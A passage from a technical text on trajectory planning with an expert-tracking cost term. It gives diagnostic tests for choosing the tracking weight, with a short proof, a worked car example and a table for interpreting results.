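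The next test is to vary $w$ from zero through several powers of ten, with the same state weights, start states and computing time. The designer should record both the task cost the planner predicts and the result when the robot executes the plan. For a planner that always finds the true minimum, the predicted task cost can't fall as $w$ rises. To see why, let $p_1$ be the best plan at weight $w_1$ and $p_2$ the best plan at a larger weight $w_2$. With task cost $f$ and unweighted tracking cost $T$,

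$$f(p_1)+w_1T(p_1)\le f(p_2)+w_1T(p_2)$$

$$f(p_2)+w_2T(p_2)\le f(p_1)+w_2T(p_1)$$

Adding the two lines gives $T(p_2)\le T(p_1)$, and the first line then gives $f(p_1)\le f(p_2)$. If the predicted task cost falls anyway as $w$ rises, the planner was missing better plans at the lower weight, and tracking is helping the search. If the predicted cost rises but the real result improves, tracking is probably compensating for a wrong model or a short horizon. If the predicted cost and the real result both get worse, the extra weight is only adding bias.

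The designer should repeat this test with different start states and models, such as by moving the box 20 cm, changing its mass or adding a delay. If moving the box causes failures, the reference probably needs adapting. If a small change in friction causes failures from the original start, the reference may leave too little margin. If a large $w$ helps only when the model is wrong, improving the model may make the large weight unnecessary.

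Replacing the expert with a worse one shows how much of the expert's error reaches the plan. In the car example with $w=1$, lowering the expert's speed from 8 to 7 m/s lowers the planned speed from 9 to 8.5 m/s, so the plan changes by half as much as the expert. The expert hardly affects the plan when this ratio is near zero, and the planner is mostly copying when it is near one. The worse experts should include one that takes a different route, since a planner may ignore small changes but still follow the expert round the wrong side of an obstacle.

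Finally, the designer can take the finished plan, set $w=0$ and continue optimising from there. For a learned policy, the equivalent is to continue training without the tracking reward.

| Predicted task cost | Real result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Tracking adds little bias near this plan |
| Falls | Improves | Tracking was holding the plan back, so fading should help |
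| Falls | Gets worse | The planner is exploiting model errors or ignoring costs beyond its horizon |

This last test can miss a large loss if the plan is in the wrong valley. With the expert at +0.8 in the two-valley example, removing the tracking term lowers the cost by only 0.01, while a plan in the other valley would lower it by another 0.60. The designer can find that plan only by also starting the search from other points.
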